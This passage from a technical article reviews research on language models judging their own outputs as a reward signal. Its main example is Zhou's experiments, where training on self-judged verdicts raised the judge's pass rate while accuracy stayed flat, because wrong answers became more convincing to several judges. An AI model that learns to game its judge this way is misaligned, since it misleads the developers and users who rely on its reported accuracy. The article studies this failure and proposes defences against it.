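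According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek went further with its next main model by dropping separate numerical reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model in training judges its own outputs against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The outside evidence consists of the rubrics and what DeepSeek calls a "minimal set" of human annotations. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that the reports for DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 do not state whether the judges' scores are calibrated.

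Combining exact checks with a judge can also give the judge more influence than developers intend. A group of answers that all pass or all fail a check provides no training signal for GRPO, so developers often discard such groups. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that this filtering removed 35% to 49% of the groups with exact checks but none of those scored by a separately trained judge. If half the groups start with exact checks and half with a judge, and the filter removes 40% of the checked groups, the judge scores 62.5% of the groups that remain.

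When the same developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, but the judge's score still improved.

### More approval without more accuracy

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested the loop with no outside evidence in the training. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K and judged them itself. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones, and ran the process twice. To measure the effect, Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 other questions against GSM8K's answer key, which neither the judge nor the training used.

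Zhou kept the model's accuracy near 20% by requiring a fixed answer format and switching off its reasoning mode, to see what happens when a model makes many mistakes. The same model solved about 93% of the problems when it could reason.

Over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the model was nearly always right.

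Training made the model's wrong answers more convincing, not just its judging more lenient. On a sample of 128 questions, Zhou used the judge from before training, which accepted 65% of the original model's wrong answers and 89% of the trained model's. The accepted wrong answers from the trained model were shorter on average than those from the original, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length.

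A control experiment shows that using the judge's verdicts as the reward inflated the pass rate. With that reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. In the control run, Zhou kept the data and the training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point.

Training on the answer key gained only three points, so without reasoning, the model may have had little room to improve under any reward. The experiment is strong evidence that self-judging can inflate a pass rate, but the flat accuracy is weaker evidence that self-judging can't teach a model anything.

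### Why the gap has a ceiling

The gap here is the judge's pass rate minus the true accuracy. Let a be the accuracy, f the false-positive rate, and m the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a share 1 − m of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones:

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a)f − a·m

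Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepted about 201 of the 209 right ones and about 515 of the 791 wrong ones. It therefore accepted about 716 answers in total, 507 more than were right, which is a gap of 51 points.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, which makes f equal to 1 and m equal to 0. It then equals 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. This limit is arithmetic, since a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The experiments show how close self-training came to it.

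| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, similar problems, visible reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | – |

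With visible reasoning, the gap was small mainly because the model made few mistakes. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A small gap on an easy benchmark is therefore no evidence that the judge will be reliable on harder questions. On TruthfulQA, the gap was negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

The inflation also varied between models and between runs. Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers more strictly, accepting only 13% of the wrong ones at the start, and its gap grew less. In three of five runs with Gemma-3-12B, the gap grew from 41 points to between 56 and 63. The other two showed no inflation, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

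### Errors that also convince other judges

Zhou gave the model's answers from before and after training to models that had played no part in the training. If the model had learned only a quirk of its own judging, these other judges would catch the errors.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
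| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers, though the increase was much smaller for Llama. Even when the panel had to be unanimous, it accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Panels can reduce self-preference, but these judges tended to accept the same plausible errors.

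Requiring judges to be unanimous helps little when they tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. They do so 36.5% of the time because they tend to accept the same convincing answers. If training then made every wrong answer convincing, all three judges would accept 73% of them.

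Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73% on the smaller sample. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

*OSReward* (2026) reports that judges of computer-use tasks also tended to make the same mistakes. At least one judge in the pool reached the right verdict on 99% of the tasks, but pooling the judges did not work as well as using a better judge.

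### Making the judge answer first

Zhou argues that seeing a candidate answer biases the judge towards accepting it. The remedy is to have the judge write its own answer before using the candidate, and accept the candidate only if the two match. Another version hides the candidate until the judge has solved the problem.

| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scores the answer it is shown | 90.6% |
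| Follows an instruction to solve the problem first and reject if unsure | 71.9% |
| Writes its own answer before comparing | 1.2% |
| Solves the problem without seeing the candidate | 1.0% |

The two middle rows come from the 128-question sample and the others from the full test. Telling the judge to solve the problem helped much less than requiring it to commit to an answer. The judge that solved problems without seeing the candidate still accepted 97% of the right answers, so it wasn't just rejecting more answers overall.

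The rate is low because a judge that answers independently and requires an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If it solves 93% of the problems, its false-positive rate can't exceed 7%. The 71.9% in the second row is far above that limit, so the candidate answer must have influenced the judge's verdicts, regardless of the judge's instructions.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of commitment, because requiring a match also means the judge no longer decides the final verdict. In the experiments with Gemma, the judge that solved the problems had its reasoning mode on and a limit of 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored the shown answers had a limit of 256. Some of the improvement there may come from the extra reasoning.

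When used as a training reward, the version with the hidden candidate kept the false-positive rate at zero on about 380 wrong answers. This prevented a false improvement, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The biggest limit is that the judge has to be able to solve the task. In Zhou's main experiment, the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the writer, with its reasoning switched off, solved about 20%. In ordinary self-training, the judge and writer would have the same ability and often make the same mistakes. Hu's Qwen model, for example, gave the same letter in all five samples on most of the science questions. When that letter was wrong, a judge like this would usually choose it too and then accept the writer's answer. Zhou acknowledges that the method assumes errors are largely independent.

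Comparing a candidate with the judge's own answer also requires answers that can be matched, such as numbers. A judge can't reject a summary just because it differs from its own. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric instead. Before reading any candidate summaries of a Reddit post, for example, it might list the facts that a summary needs. The list could still omit a fact that both the writer and the judge treat as unimportant, and nobody has yet shown that a rubric works as well as matching numbers.

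### Best-of-N selection on code

The same inflation can occur without training, because picking the candidate a judge rates highest also favours convincing errors. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems and select among them, then ran hidden unit tests on the programs it chose.

With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points above the true rate. With 16 to choose from, the judge approved about 88% of the chosen programs, 58.8 points above the true rate. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests barely changed, rising from 27% to 29%.

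In a separate test, this model accepted about 45% of its wrong programs. If all 16 programs for a problem are wrong and the model's errors in judging them are independent, it will almost always approve at least one, because the chance that it rejects all 16 is 0.55¹⁶, or less than one in 10,000.

A larger judge helped, and so did making it work out its own solution first, but only if it was good enough at programming.

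| Judge of the same programs | Gap with 16 candidates, ordinary scoring | Gap when the judge commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote them | 58.8 points | 63.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 points | 22.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 points |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. A large gap remained even for the 14B judge. A judge can't compare programs by exact match as it can numbers, so it still has to decide whether a different program does the same thing.

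The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the choice of judge. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's approval rate for its chosen programs was 10.6 points below their actual pass rate. With a more lenient prompt, its approval rate for the same programs was 72.2 points above the pass rate.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Agnihotri and Kapoor report the clearest recent success of a judge without access to the reference answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on competition mathematics and changed only the reward. The judge was a separate 26-billion-parameter model from their own company, FuturixAI, and they calibrated its scores on 1,024 labelled answers. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key supplied the reward. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, so the gain was not just an effect of further training.

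The FuturixAI judge scores the answer it is shown without first committing to its own, yet the researchers found no sign that the model learned to exploit it over 100 training steps. Zhou's results therefore don't show that every such judge fails. The FuturixAI judge was much larger than the model it judged, stayed fixed during training, and had seen labelled evidence.

It did less well on problems that the model usually got wrong, giving answers an average probability of 28% of being right when only 17% were. Training on those problems alone raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training used the answer key, though the difference may be due to chance.

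| Training | Judge | Outside evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | A model applying written principles | Human principles and helpfulness labels | Less harmful than training on human labels, according to crowdworkers |
| Shao and colleagues | Trained verifier, then the model itself | Expert grades for proofs and analyses | 118 out of 120 on the Putnam |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Separate, larger model | 1,024 labelled answers | Accuracy up 4.6 points |
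| Zhou, ordinary scoring | The model itself | None | Pass rate up 22 points, accuracy flat |
| Zhou, hidden candidate | The model itself, with reasoning | None | No false positives, accuracy roughly flat |

In every case of clear improvement in this table, the judge had outside evidence. But such evidence isn't strictly necessary, since Qi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Gemma model got better at logic puzzles after one round of training on its own verdicts. Such gains may soon stop, as those measured by Song and colleagues did within two or three rounds.

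A judge with a high false-positive rate does little damage if nearly all the model's answers are right, but a great deal if most are wrong. This is a problem for self-improvement because a model has the most to learn from the questions it most often gets wrong, and those are also the questions where it is least able to check its answers by solving the problem independently.

These studies differ in their tasks, models and training methods, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes. Zhou's control with the answer key is the clearest evidence, because only the reward changed. It also suggests that, for tasks with known answers, developers can test the judge with little extra work by keeping some labelled questions out of training and comparing its pass rate with true accuracy after each round. For summaries, they would need fresh human ratings, like the expert checks that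 Ye and Benton built into their method.
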